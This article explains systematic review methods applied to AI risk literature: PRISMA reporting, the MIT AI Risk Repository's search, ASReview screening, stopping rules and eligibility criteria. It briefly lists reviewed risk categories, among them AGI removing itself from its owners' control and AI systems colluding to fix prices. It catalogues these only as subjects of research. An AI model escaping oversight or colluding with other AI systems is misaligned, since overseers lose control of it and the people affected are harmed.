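# Systematic review methods for AI risk literature

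## What is a systematic review, and how does it apply to documents about AI risk?

A systematic review is a review of existing documents that follows a method set in advance and reported in full. Reviewers pose a question, search for every document that bears on it, select documents by written rules, extract the same types of information from each one, and combine the results. In an ordinary literature review, reviewers make most of these choices without reporting them. The method developed in medicine, and researchers have since applied it to documents about artificial intelligence, including the many lists of AI risks that academics, governments and companies have published.

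Medicine needed systematic reviews because no doctor or health official can read everything. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021), a guide to writing up systematic reviews, describes the overwhelming volume of research that decision makers would face without them. Selection is also a problem. Someone who reads ten trials out of a hundred can reach very different conclusions depending on which ten, and readers of the resulting article cannot tell how the writer picked them. A published method lets readers check the selection and lets a second team repeat or update the review.

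Systematic reviews are slow. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automating reviews, cites a survey of 195 completed reviews that took a mean of 67.3 weeks from registration to publication and had a mean of five authors. It also cites an estimate of about US$141,000 in staff costs for a single review. AI develops quickly, so a reviewer of AI documents has to assume that the literature will have changed by the time the review is published.

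### The stages in order

Two reviews illustrate the stages. The first is a medical review of whether, in low- and middle-income countries, psychological treatment for common mental disorders works less well for women who also experience intimate partner violence. Page and colleagues reprint its abstract as a model. The second is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Risk Repository* how they built it.

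A review has to begin with a question narrow enough that two people would mostly agree on whether a given document bears on it. For the Repository, the question was roughly which risks existing frameworks contain. An AI risk framework is a document, or part of one, that sets out a structured list or classification of AI risks. The team also defined "risk", borrowing from the Society for Risk Analysis, as the possibility of something unfortunate happening in connection with developing or deploying AI.

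The team then writes a protocol, or plan for the review, and usually registers it publicly before searching. This is meant to stop reviewers from adjusting the rules after seeing which documents they let in. The medical reviewers registered theirs on PROSPERO, a public register of reviews. Slattery and colleagues registered theirs in April 2024 and later added two exclusion criteria, which removed documents about a single category of risk and documents about sources of risk or how to assess risk. This was a real change to the review's scope, but they disclosed it, and a sceptical reader can use the protocol to ask what the database would have looked like under the original rules.

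The search then gathers candidates from databases, reference lists, websites and experts. Reviewers aim for high recall, meaning that they want to find as large a share of all relevant documents as they can, and they pay for it in precision, the share of what they find that is relevant. Screening removes the rest, first on title and abstract and then on the full text. The medical team began with 8,122 records and judged 21 eligible. Slattery and colleagues began with 17,288, used software to cut down the number they had to read, examined 91 full texts and included 43 documents. In both reviews about one record in 400 survived. (Experts' recommendations up to December 2025 later brought the Repository to 74 documents.)

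Extraction means copying the same defined items out of every included document. In a medical review these are mostly numbers, such as how many patients a trial had and how their symptoms changed. The Repository team copied the name, description and page number of each risk category and subcategory into its own spreadsheet row. There are 1,725 of these rows, called risk entries.

The two reviews differ in how they appraise their sources. Medical reviewers judge how far they can trust each study, for example by checking whether patients were really allocated to treatments at random and whether many dropped out. The team in the example used a standard tool from Cochrane, an organisation that produces health reviews, and rated the trials' risk of bias as low to moderate. Slattery and colleagues go from extraction to synthesis without grading the frameworks. They observe that many frameworks put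 broad coverage ahead of mutually exclusive categories and that few describe any process for revision, but these observations do not affect the count. An entry from one of the 26 preprints in the database counts as much as one from any of the 25 peer-reviewed articles.

The appraisal step fell away because most of what a medical appraisal tool covers, such as randomisation, has no counterpart in a taxonomy. Reviewers could still grade frameworks on whether they define their categories or give evidence for them, which would help readers distinguish documented harms from conjecture.

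Synthesis combines the extracted material, either by calculating a result or by arranging ideas. The Repository team arranged ideas using best-fit framework synthesis. They coded entries against an existing classification, then revised it to accommodate entries that did not fit. The last stage is the report. Mistakes at any stage affect only the stages that follow. Cruz and colleagues point out that if the search misses a record, reviewers cannot recover it during synthesis.

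### What PRISMA does and does not guarantee

In most systematic reviews, the reviewers now state that they followed PRISMA, the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses. PRISMA consists of a 27-item checklist and a template for the flow diagram that tracks records from search to inclusion. The first version appeared in 2009, and more than 60,000 reports had cited it by August 2020, according to its replacement, *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021).

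Under the PRISMA checklist, reviewers should report the full search strategy for every database and the date of the last search. They should state how many people screened each record and whether those people worked independently. They should name documents that nearly qualified and explain why each was excluded. The 2020 version also has items for protocol changes, competing interests and the public availability of data. *PRISMA-LLM (2026)* and *ARISMA (2026)* add guidance for teams that use language models in their reviews.

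Page and colleagues state that PRISMA 2020 should not be used to judge how well a review was conducted, and that other tools exist for that purpose. If one person screens ten thousand abstracts over a weekend without a second reader, and the article reports this, it satisfies the reporting item even though the screening was poor. PRISMA gives readers a chance to notice such problems, though imperfectly. Observational studies associate the 2009 checklist with more complete reporting, but Page and colleagues concede that adherence could improve.

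Page and colleagues designed the PRISMA checklist mainly for reviews of health interventions. They think many items apply more widely, but some barely apply to a review of risk frameworks, such as those covering the effect measure (for example, a risk ratio) and certainty in the body of evidence for an outcome. When a review of AI risks "follows PRISMA", the phrase mostly refers to the search, the screening and the flow diagram.

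### Reviews that measure and reviews that arrange

The same review can have more than one label, because "systematic" describes the procedure, "scoping" the aim and "meta-" the kind of source. A scoping review maps what a literature contains without estimating an effect, and PRISMA has an extension for it. A meta-review takes other reviews, taxonomies or frameworks as its sources. Slattery and colleagues accurately call their work a "meta-review" in the title and a systematic review in the methods.

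The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* is an "evidence scan" of measures against AI risk, which is less thorough than a systematic review. The team released it early because it saw growing demand, and planned to follow it with a systematic review.

For understanding AI risk reviews, the more important division is between pooling a measured effect and arranging concepts. The medical reviewers pooled. They ran a meta-analysis, which is the statistical step and not another word for the whole review. In the common random-effects form that they used, the combined effect is a weighted average:

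$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the effect in study $i$, $v_i$ is the variance of that study's estimate, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect between studies. More precise studies therefore get more weight. For anxiety, with five treatments and 728 participants, the women who reported violence improved by 0.31 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.57). The reviewers had predicted the reverse. For depression, the difference was 0.10 (−0.04 to 0.25), so the data are compatible with no difference.

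The findings of a review like this can show that its authors were wrong in a way that a review arranging concepts cannot, because the second kind produces a classification. A classification needs different tests: how useful it is, how complete it is, and how easily other people can apply it.

### What changes with AI risk

In medicine, the unit of a review is the study, which Page and colleagues distinguish from the reports that describe it. One trial may produce a protocol, a main article and a later article on side effects, and a careful reviewer groups all of them under that trial before counting anything. A risk framework has no underlying trial, so if a team publishes its taxonomy three times with small changes, the reviewer has no list of patients to check and must judge whether to count one framework or three.

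There is also usually no effect to pool in documents about AI risk. The percentages in the Repository measure the share of frameworks that cover a subject, with every framework weighted equally. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in 7% of the frameworks, and the welfare of AI systems appears in 3%, or two documents. These figures can look like findings about risk, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe any of the risks is.

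The data in a medical review are measurements, whereas the data in an AI risk review are other people's categories, which are often vague. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which in one framework means that a model might leak sensitive information from its training data and in another means freedom from government surveillance. Different names can also cover the same risk. The team chose to copy entries as they were originally presented and to interpret as little as possible. This kept the database faithful to its sources but let in some odd entries. When coding the entries by cause, the team discarded 87 that did not fit its definition of a risk; one read "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of how regulation was a danger. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems, notes that equivalent ideas from different frameworks also stay in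 the database as separate entries. The total of 1,725 is therefore a count of entries, and the number of distinct risks is smaller but can't be worked out from that total.

### The main reviews so far

The earliest reviews were about ethics more than risk. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed the guidelines that public bodies and companies were then issuing to find common principles. Later reviews had narrower subjects. *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) covered systems that produce text and images, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk and colleagues, 2024) covered large-scale harm to society. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed the research literature on AI safety. The two MIT databases are the broadest of the group.

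| Review | Question | Documents included | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues (2019) | Which principles recur in AI ethics guidelines? | Guidelines from public and private bodies | List of shared principles |
| McLean and colleagues (2023) | Which risks of artificial general intelligence appear in the literature? | 16 articles | 6 risk categories |
| Hagendorff (2024) | Which ethical issues does generative AI raise? | Literature on generative AI ethics | Taxonomy of issues |
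| Uuk and colleagues (2024) | What systemic risks does general-purpose AI pose? | Literature on systemic risk | Taxonomy of risks and their sources |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) | What do AI safety researchers work on? | AI safety papers | Map of problems and methods |
| Slattery and colleagues (2026) | Which risks appear in existing AI risk frameworks? | 74 documents | 1,725 risk entries, two taxonomies |
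| AI Risk Mitigation Database, first version (2025) | Which measures against AI risk appear in existing frameworks? | 13 frameworks | 831 mitigations in 23 subcategories |

The review by McLean, Read and colleagues (2023) is an early example of applying the medical method to a literature with almost no measurements. It covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. They followed PRISMA and ended with 16 articles. A summary on the MIT AI Risk Repository's website, *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), lists the six categories they arrived at: AGI removing itself from its owners' control, AGI with unsafe goals, the development of unsafe AGI, AGI with poor ethics and values, inadequate management of AGI, and existential risks. Philosophical discussion was by far the most common method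 in the articles. McLean and colleagues complained that there were few peer-reviewed articles, little modelling of risk and no standard terminology.

A careful search could not fix those problems. The six categories also overlap. They mix causes, such as poor management, with outcomes, such as existential catastrophe, so a single scenario could fall under both. It is also hard to see how unsafe goals differ from poor values in practice. Slattery and colleagues found the same mixture of causes and outcomes on a larger scale and built two taxonomies in response, one for how a risk comes about and one for the kind of harm.

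The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* presents the first version of the mitigation database, a sister project to the Repository. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) reports that the team could place 815 of the 831 mitigations (98%) in its taxonomy, whereas Slattery and colleagues could place only 87% of their risk entries in their taxonomy of harms. These percentages are not a fair comparison of the two taxonomies, because the mitigation team extracted only items that already met its definition of a mitigation. The Repository team copied entries first and discarded some later, so entries that did not fit lowered its percentage.

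## How do reviewers search for AI risk documents, and how do they decide to stop?

The recall and precision of a search are both simple fractions:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{all relevant documents}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{all documents found}}$$

Suppose 100 AI risk frameworks exist and a search returns 2,000 records, 80 of which are frameworks. Recall is 80% and precision is 4%. Adding alternative search terms usually raises recall but lowers precision.

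Reviewers can easily measure a search's precision by reading everything it returned and counting the relevant documents, but recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many relevant documents exist. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) points out the same problem in screening, where reviewers who stop before reading every record cannot know what share of the relevant ones they have seen. At best, reviewers can search and stop in ways that make high recall likely, then look for indirect signs of whether they achieved it.

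### The search string

Slattery and colleagues ran the database search for the AI Risk Repository on 4 April 2024. To match, a record needed at least one term from each of three groups in its title, abstract or keywords:

- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"
- "framework", "review", or any word that begins with "taxonom"
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

Another filter kept only documents in English. The team ran this search string in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and on seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv, SSRN, Research Square, medRxiv, TechRxiv, bioRxiv and ChemRxiv.

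A document must match at least one term in each of the three groups, so adding terms to a group widens the search, but the search misses any document that fails even one group. A paper that uses "machine learning", "language model" or "algorithm" throughout and never "AI" fails the first group. A paper described as a "survey", "typology" or "classification" can fail the second, even though the inclusion criteria explicitly cover "other structured classifications". A paper about "threats", "dangers", "failures" or "safety" can fail the third. The team also lists "overview" among its search terms, but the printed search string doesn't contain it.

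The search string could have matched some of the Repository's most cited documents only through their abstracts or keywords. The titles *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* and *The ethics of ChatGPT* contain no term from any of the three groups, and the title *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* satisfies only the first.

The database search probably didn't lead the team to these three documents. The first 21 entries in the list of included documents are in alphabetical order by author, and the database search supplied exactly 21 documents. All three documents appear after the alphabetical order ends, as does *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, whose title would have matched all three groups of search terms if the string had included "overview". If the first 21 entries are the ones from the database search, then the team found several of the field's best-known documents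 by other routes. Vocabulary may not explain every missed document, since a search can also miss a document because no database holds it or because the screeners stopped before they reached it.

The search string already returns many irrelevant papers, and adding the missing terms "machine learning" and "safety" would bring in many more. An abstract about using AI to predict patients' risk of heart disease can easily contain "AI", "review" and "risk", and three of the seven preprint servers specialise in medicine, biology and chemistry. Slattery and colleagues tested terms over several rounds and chose those that best balanced finding relevant records with leaving out irrelevant ones. This is reasonable, but reviewers can't learn much from a pilot search about documents that no version of the string would match.

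The Repository's string may also have worked differently from one server to the next, because it relies on combining AND with OR, and search engines differ in which operator they apply first. Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, avoided combining them in a single query for this reason. Brackets remove the ambiguity if the search engine supports them, so a team that uses one string in eight places would do well to check that each one does.

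### Where the 74 documents came from

Slattery and colleagues list two sources for their 17,288 records, one of 13,171 and one of 4,192. These add up to 75 more than the total, perhaps because of duplicates. The 13,171 records almost certainly came from the databases, because two screeners each labelled a random 1% of the search results, 264 records between them, and 1% of 13,171 is 132, or half of 264. The other 4,192 would then have come from citation searching and the first round of expert advice.

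In citation searching, reviewers start from the documents they have already included and check everything those documents cite (backward searching) and everything that cites them (forward searching). The Repository team did both, using Scopus, Google Scholar and the preprint servers. They also sent their preliminary list to the people who wrote the included documents and to other experts, and asked what was missing.

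Of the 17,288 records, people screened 7,945 and left 9,343 unread. One author screened all the records from citation searching and experts. If those sources supplied 4,192 of the records, the two database screeners read about 3,750, or 28% of what the databases returned. The table shows how the 43 documents in the first version and the 31 added later entered the Repository.

| Route | Documents | Share of the first 43 | Share of all 74 |
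|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | 21 | 49% | 28% |
| Citation searching | 13 | 30% | 18% |
| Experts, first round | 9 | 21% | 12% |
| Later recommendations | 31 | n/a | 42% |

So the part of the review that most people have in mind when they hear "systematic", the database search with its string and its flow diagram, supplied 28% of the documents. It would be unfair to read this as a recall of 28%, because a search in April 2024 could not find documents from 2025. The 49% is a better guide. It is roughly a ceiling on the recall of the database search together with its screening, since any framework that nobody found would lower it further. (It is only rough because a few of the other 22 documents may have appeared shortly after the search date.)

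A recall of about half is more a reason to use several search routes than a criticism of this team, whose other two routes more than doubled the yield. A review of AI risk documents that relies on a database search alone risks missing many relevant ones.

Since then, the team has found new frameworks only through recommendations. Twice a year it screens proposals from a public form, contact with authors and conversations with experts. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it received 44 proposals and included 22 (50%). Between March and December 2025 it received 78 and included 9 (12%). The lower inclusion rate could mean that few eligible frameworks are left to find, or equally that the form attracted more people who hadn't read the criteria. Only a new database search would help to distinguish between these explanations.

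The updates also lag behind publication. Two of the documents featured in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (December 2025) date from 2024. Rerunning the old search string might not have caught one of them, *A Survey on Responsible LLMs*, any sooner, because its title contains neither "AI" nor any term from the second group.

### How ASReview chooses what to show next

Reading 13,171 abstracts in duplicate takes a long time, and nearly all of that time goes on irrelevant ones. The Repository team therefore used ASReview, a free program that van de Schoot, de Bruin and colleagues (2021), in *An open source machine learning framework for efficient and transparent systematic reviews*, designed to speed up the screening of titles and abstracts. It relies on active learning, which works in a loop:

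1. The reviewer labels a few records as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The program trains a model on those labels and scores every unread record.
3. It shows the reviewer the record with the highest score.
4. The reviewer labels that record, the program retrains, and the loop continues.

If the model ranks the records well, the reviewer sees the relevant ones early and mostly irrelevant ones after that. A person still makes every decision to include a record. The time saved comes entirely from records that no one reads, so it depends on when the reviewer stops.

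To decide this, the team followed a procedure called SAFE. Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, drafted it in late 2022 and revised it after a meeting with 26 information specialists, data scientists and users of such software. It has four phases. Reviewers label a random set of records as training data, screen with a simple model, switch to a different model to see whether the first one overlooked anything, and finally recheck records that they rejected. In the second phase they go on until they meet four conditions:

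1. They have found every "key paper", meaning a paper that they knew in advance to be relevant.
2. They have read at least twice as many records as they estimate to be relevant in the whole set.
3. They have read at least 10% of the whole set.
4. They have found nothing relevant in the last 50 records.

Slattery and colleagues write that these conditions aim for a recall of 95%. Boetje and van de Schoot, however, present the 10% and the 50 only as examples, call the values in their diagram arbitrary, and leave each team to choose its own. The Repository team used the example values unchanged.

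### The key paper that went missing

The team had four key papers: McLean and colleagues' review of artificial general intelligence, Weidinger's taxonomy of risks from language models, Steimers and Schneider's paper on sources of risk in AI systems, and Critch and Russell's taxonomy of societal-scale risks. The screeners had found only three of them when they met the second, third and fourth stopping conditions. The model had ranked the remaining paper several thousand records further down.

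Slattery and colleagues attributed this to a bug, and they may be right, but a working model could easily produce the same result. The first model represented each record by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare across the set (TF-IDF). It then used a simple classifier, naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence for or against relevance. Such a model gives a low score to a relevant abstract that shares few words with the relevant abstracts found so far. Boetje and van de Schoot included the third phase of SAFE for this situation.

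The team then switched to a second model, a small neural network that used sBERT, a language model that turns passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Danger" and "hazard" can then count as similar despite their different spellings. The team trained the network on the labels they already had, and both screeners found the missing paper within the first two records. They continued until they had screened another 50 records in a row without finding a relevant one. Then they went back through their rejected records, using the same stopping rule.

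The procedure worked here because of the condition about key papers. If the team had stopped when the other three conditions were met, it would have missed a document it already knew was important, and presumably any unknown documents with similar wording.

### What 50 misses in a row can prove

Imagine that the unread records come in random order and that a share $p$ of them are relevant. The chance of reading 50 and finding nothing is

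$$(1-p)^{50}$$

For the Repository, with 9,343 unread records, this gives:

| Share of unread records that are relevant | Chance of 50 misses in a row | Relevant records still unread |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 467 |
| 1% | 61% | 93 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 9 |

A run of 50 misses is therefore decent evidence that fewer than 5% of the remaining records are relevant, but almost no evidence about how far below 5% the share is. Lower shares matter here because the whole database search led to only 21 included documents. If one in a thousand unread records would have qualified, the team missed nine more documents, and its recall within the pool was 70%. If the records were in random order, the team would need a run of about 3,000 misses to reject a share of 0.1% at the usual 5% significance level. Checking for a run of 50 after every record also gives a team many chances to stop at a run that occurred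 by luck.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen describe the underlying mistake in stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row. Recall depends on how many relevant records remain unread. That number is the share of unread records that are relevant multiplied by the total number unread, and the 50 records give information only about the share. The better the model performs, the earlier such a run comes and the more records are still unread.

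ASReview puts the records most likely to be relevant first, so the 50 misses are the 50 best candidates the model could find, and the thousands below them should be worse. If so, the table is too pessimistic, perhaps by a lot. This assumes that a relevant record is at least as likely to be near the top of the pile as anywhere else in it. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen think this assumption is generally reasonable, and their simulations support it, but it failed for the missing key paper. The model scores records by their resemblance to earlier finds, so the relevant records found last are the ones least like the rest. Fifty misses in ranked order are therefore good evidence only that few documents of the kinds already found remain. This is a serious limitation for a review meant to discover unusual categories of AI risk.

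The second condition adds almost nothing for a topic like this one. If the estimated share of relevant records is below 5%, reviewers who meet the third condition by screening 10% of the set have already screened twice the estimated number of relevant records, as the second requires. The true share for the Repository was under 1%. The third condition requires reviewers to read about 1,300 of the 13,171 records, which protects them against an unlucky run early on, and the team read many more than that.

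The key papers test recall directly, but there are only four of them. If true recall were 80%, reviewers would still find all four 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). If it were 50%, they would find all four only 6% of the time. The condition can therefore reveal a severe shortfall in recall, but it can easily miss a moderate one. Key papers are also famous and easy to recognise. All four have "risk" in the title, which makes them easier to find than the documents reviewers have reason to worry about missing.

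### Tests of the stopping rules

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested the 50-in-a-row rule on its own, using 21 sets of records from completed reviews in medicine and computer science. People had already labelled every record, so true recall was known. They ran the process 100 times on each set. The rule saved an average of 41% of the reading, but in 39% of cases it stopped before recall had reached 95%. Waiting for 200 irrelevant records in a row was also unreliable. In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024), Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues add that the 5th percentile of recall was as low as 53%, so an unlucky team could miss almost half of the relevant records. They conclude that "arbitrary stopping criteria have no place in high-quality systematic reviews".

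That is a strong case against using the rule alone, but SAFE as a whole does much better. In *To include or not to include?*, Verdonschot, Dilles and colleagues (2026) simulated SAFE on four sets of 3,475 to 16,218 records from reviews about managing medication. The final reviews included between 0.08% and 1% of the records in each set, which is close to the Repository's share. In three of the sets, the best configuration found every included study after 10–11% of the records had been screened. In the fourth, it found only 87% of them, while an older, simpler model found them all.

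Verdonschot and colleagues could identify the best configuration because they already knew which records were relevant, whereas a team with a new topic has to guess. Medical abstracts also tend to use standard terms, while papers on AI risk can describe the same thing as a harm, a failure mode or an ethical challenge, so results from medication reviews may overstate how well the method works for AI risk. Still, the Repository team switched models, read more than a quarter of the database records and found its missing key paper, so it probably missed more documents because of its search string than because of its stopping rule.

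A team that wants an actual guarantee can get one from Callaghan and Müller-Hansen. Their method is to stop the active learning at some point, draw a random sample from the unread records, and test whether recall could still be below the target. If $K$ relevant records remain among $N$ unread ones, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

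The Repository's team found 21 documents and left 9,343 records unread. If recall were below 95%, at least two relevant documents would remain among those records. To bring the chance of missing both down to 5%, the team would have to draw about 7,250 records at random and find nothing relevant. If recall were below 80%, at least six would remain, so a draw of about 3,700 would be enough to rule that out with the same confidence. Relevant documents are so rare in a search like this that being nearly certain of high recall takes almost as much reading as screening every record. In the 2020 tests, these statistical rules saved 15–17% of the reading on average, against 41% for the run of 50.

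This explains why reviewers like heuristics, and a team with a small budget may be right to use one, but it should say what it is giving up. Callaghan and colleagues ask reviewers who stop for practical reasons to still report how confident they are of having reached a given recall. Reviewers could estimate this roughly from a random sample of even 500 unread records. If none were relevant, they could rule out a relevant share above about 0.6%, or some 56 of the Repository's unread records. That could still be a worrying number of missed records, but readers would be able to judge it for themselves.

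### Stopping after the first 25 results

Hagendorff decided when to stop searching for his review of generative AI ethics before he started. He wrote 29 keyword combinations, such as "ethic*" with "ChatGPT", and searched for each in Google Scholar, arXiv and PhilPapers, a philosophy database, taking at most the first 25 results from each database. He also gave five prompts to Elicit, an AI-based search engine for papers, and took the first 50 results for each. This produced 1,674 results, or 1,120 after he removed duplicates, and 162 of those 1,120 passed screening.

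The review of generative AI ethics included about one document for every seven records, whereas the Repository's database search yielded about one for every 630. Part of the difference comes from the review's broader criteria, since any paper with a sustained discussion of the ethics of generative AI could qualify. The rest comes from relying on the search engines' ranking of results. One person can screen all 1,120 abstracts without a stopping rule.

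Hagendorff's cap excludes relevant papers ranked 26th or lower. One of his queries combined "risk" with "language model". *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, the Weidinger paper that served as a key paper for the Repository, has both terms in its title and is one of the most cited documents in the field, but he found it only through citation searching. Presumably it ranked below the cut-off, and a search that can miss such a prominent paper can also miss many obscure ones. Citation searching added 14 documents in all, and watching for new publications until January 2024 added three, for a total of 179. Hagendorff acknowledges that the cap may have excluded relevant sources. He also judged the cited works by title alone, because reading all their abstracts would have taken too long.

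Ranked results are also hard to repeat. Hagendorff used a blank Google Scholar account so that his browsing history would not affect the order. But a search engine's ranking changes as papers gain citations and companies adjust their algorithms, so a second team that ran the same queries a year later would get a different top 25 results. A team repeating a Boolean search in Scopus can at least restrict the dates and expect to recover most of the same records.

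A cap also makes the choice of queries matter more. Five of Hagendorff's 29 queries concerned AI safety or alignment, and none named fairness or privacy. Each safety query could add up to 25 papers from each source, regardless of the relative size of the safety literature. When he ranked topics by how often they came up, safety came second. Fairness came first without a query of its own, so the queries didn't fully determine the ranking, but Hagendorff warns that his search terms affected the proportions.

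The first version of the AI Risk Mitigation Database is at the far end of this scale. According to *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, the team started from documents it had come across in earlier projects, then checked their references, followed relevant authors and organisations on social media, and looked through the publications of organisations that work on AI risk management. It ended with 13 documents. This method lets a well-connected group quickly find documents it is already partly aware of. However, the team can't estimate recall or precision because there is no fixed set of records to count, and an outsider would have to follow the same people to repeat the search.

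### What experts add, and whom they leave out

Asking experts is an efficient way to find relevant documents. About one in four of the documents that people recommended to the Repository after its launch qualified. Experts can suggest frameworks that a database search could miss, such as one that came out last week, is described as a "survey of threats", or is on a company website that Scopus doesn't index. The Repository's taxonomy has also grown from 23 subdomains to 24, with the addition of multi-agent risks. This subdomain presumably came from recommendations, since every document added after the first 43 was recommended.

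Experts tend to recommend work they know, which is often by their colleagues. The specialists whom Boetje and van de Schoot consulted expected this bias in experts' choice of key papers, so they advised against training a model on those papers. The bias matters more when the recommended documents go straight into the review.

The Repository's method could strengthen the effect, because many of the experts had written documents that the team had already included, and they are likely to know work that resembles their own. Citation searching also tends to find similar work, since authors cite the people they read. If the first search missed a community, such as engineers who write about "failure modes" in industrial systems, the included authors and their reference lists are unlikely to lead to it. A public form helps because anyone can use it, but the people with the strongest reason to fill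 it in are those who have just written a framework and want it in a well-known database.

Showing experts the preliminary list saved them from naming documents that the team already had, but it also meant that their nominations weren't an independent check on the search. The team could have had that check by asking for nominations before showing the list. If experts who hadn't seen the list named 30 eligible frameworks, and the search had found 15 of them, that would suggest a recall of about 50%. The estimate would probably be too high, because experts and databases both favour prominent work, but getting it would take only a slightly longer email.

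Biased selection matters for the Repository's percentages, but much less for readers who want a checklist of possible harms, since every useful document adds to it. Experts and other recommenders supplied 40 of the 74 documents (54%), so a statement like "7% of frameworks cover multi-agent risks" largely describes frameworks that somebody chose to recommend. The percentages have changed as the collection has grown. In the first version, 51% of risk entries presented an AI system as the cause of the risk, compared with 42% across all 74 documents. Newer frameworks may place less emphasis on AI as the cause, or the recommenders' interests may have differed from those of the writers found through the database search. The team could separate these explanations by labelling each document with how it was found and reporting the percentages for each group.

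## What counts as an AI risk framework?

Reviewers decide which search results to keep by applying written rules called eligibility criteria. Health reviewers usually build these rules from four elements, known as PICO: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. In the review of psychological treatment described earlier, the population was people with common mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries, the intervention was psychological treatment, and the outcomes included anxiety and depression. The comparison in a trial of such treatment is whatever participants outside the treatment group received, such as usual care. A screener with these rules can settle most cases by checking a fact. For example, the screener would exclude a trial of an antidepressant because a drug is not a psychological treatment.

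PICO doesn't work for AI risk frameworks because they involve no patients or treatment. If a reviewer treated AI as the intervention and harm as the outcome, almost any paper on AI ethics would qualify. Reviewers of AI risk frameworks want a particular type of document, so their criteria have to describe what its writers set out to do, which is harder to judge than whether a trial tested a drug.

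### The AI Risk Repository's criteria

Slattery and colleagues looked for documents that mainly propose a framework, taxonomy or other structured classification of AI risks across several locations and industries. They gave a reason for each exclusion.

| Excluded | Reason |
|---|---|
| Documents that only cite or discuss existing frameworks | The team wanted to take each risk from its original source |
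| Documents about one location, one sector or one very specific tool, such as the image generator DALL-E | The team wanted broad classifications |
| Documents about one category of risk | The team wanted broad classifications |
| Documents about sources of risk in the abstract, or about how to assess risk | These do not classify the risks themselves |
| Documents about the consequences of AI that name no specific risks | The team was interested in classifying risks |
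| Book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and protocols | In pilot searches they added many records to screen but few relevant ones |

The team also excluded documents in languages other than English, for lack of resources to retrieve and translate them.

Most of these rules follow from the aim of collecting broad lists. The rule about book chapters and theses is meant to save effort, which may be sensible, but it is unrelated to whether a work contains a framework. It excludes even a thesis with an excellent taxonomy of AI risks.

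Other rules are clear but harder to apply. Of the 74 documents in the Repository, 27 are literature reviews or surveys. These qualify if they arrange existing work in a new way, and a screener has to decide how much rearrangement is enough. Screeners also can't rely on the word "risk", because only 12 of the 74 documents define it and many of the others refer to "harms", "ethical issues" or "social impacts".

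Two of the included documents seem to fail the requirement to name specific risks, since the team later found nothing in them that it could code under either of its taxonomies. One is *Summary Report: Binary Classification Model for Credit Risk*, from the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore. Judging by the title, it concerns one model in one industry, and the "risk" is that borrowers won't repay their loans. The team found it by consulting experts. Including the two documents may have been a mistake, but it did little harm, because the team left both out when it calculated the percentage of documents that cover each type of risk. Those percentages are therefore shares of 72 documents.

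### Three documents under the same rules

The criteria are easier to judge when applied to real documents. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2022) is clearly eligible. *Fairness and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrara, 2023), a survey of the sources of bias and ways to address it, is clearly ineligible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) is a borderline case.

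| Criterion | Weidinger | Ferrara | Hammond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a classification | Yes, six areas of risk with subcategories | Arguably, since it covers sources and impacts of bias | Yes, three types of failure and a list of risk factors |
| Covers several sectors | Yes | Yes | Yes, including driving, markets and the military |
| Covers several kinds of risk | Yes | No | Disputable |
| Names specific risks | Yes, such as leaking private information | Yes | Yes, such as collusion between AI systems |
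| Decision | Include | Exclude | Depends on the reader |

The main possible objection to Weidinger's taxonomy, that it covers only language models, is weak. Few readers would call these a "very specific" tool, because they are a broad class of systems with uses in every industry. Ferrara's survey is an equally clear case under Slattery and colleagues' single-category rule, which they illustrate with documents solely about types of unfair decision-making.

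Hammond's paper divides multi-agent risks into conflict, collusion and miscoordination, where systems with the same goal get in each other's way. In one example of miscoordination, driving models trained on either American or Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. A reviewer could include the paper because it covers very different harms, such as a traffic jam and a secret agreement to fix prices, or exclude it because they all belong to one category, multi-agent risk.

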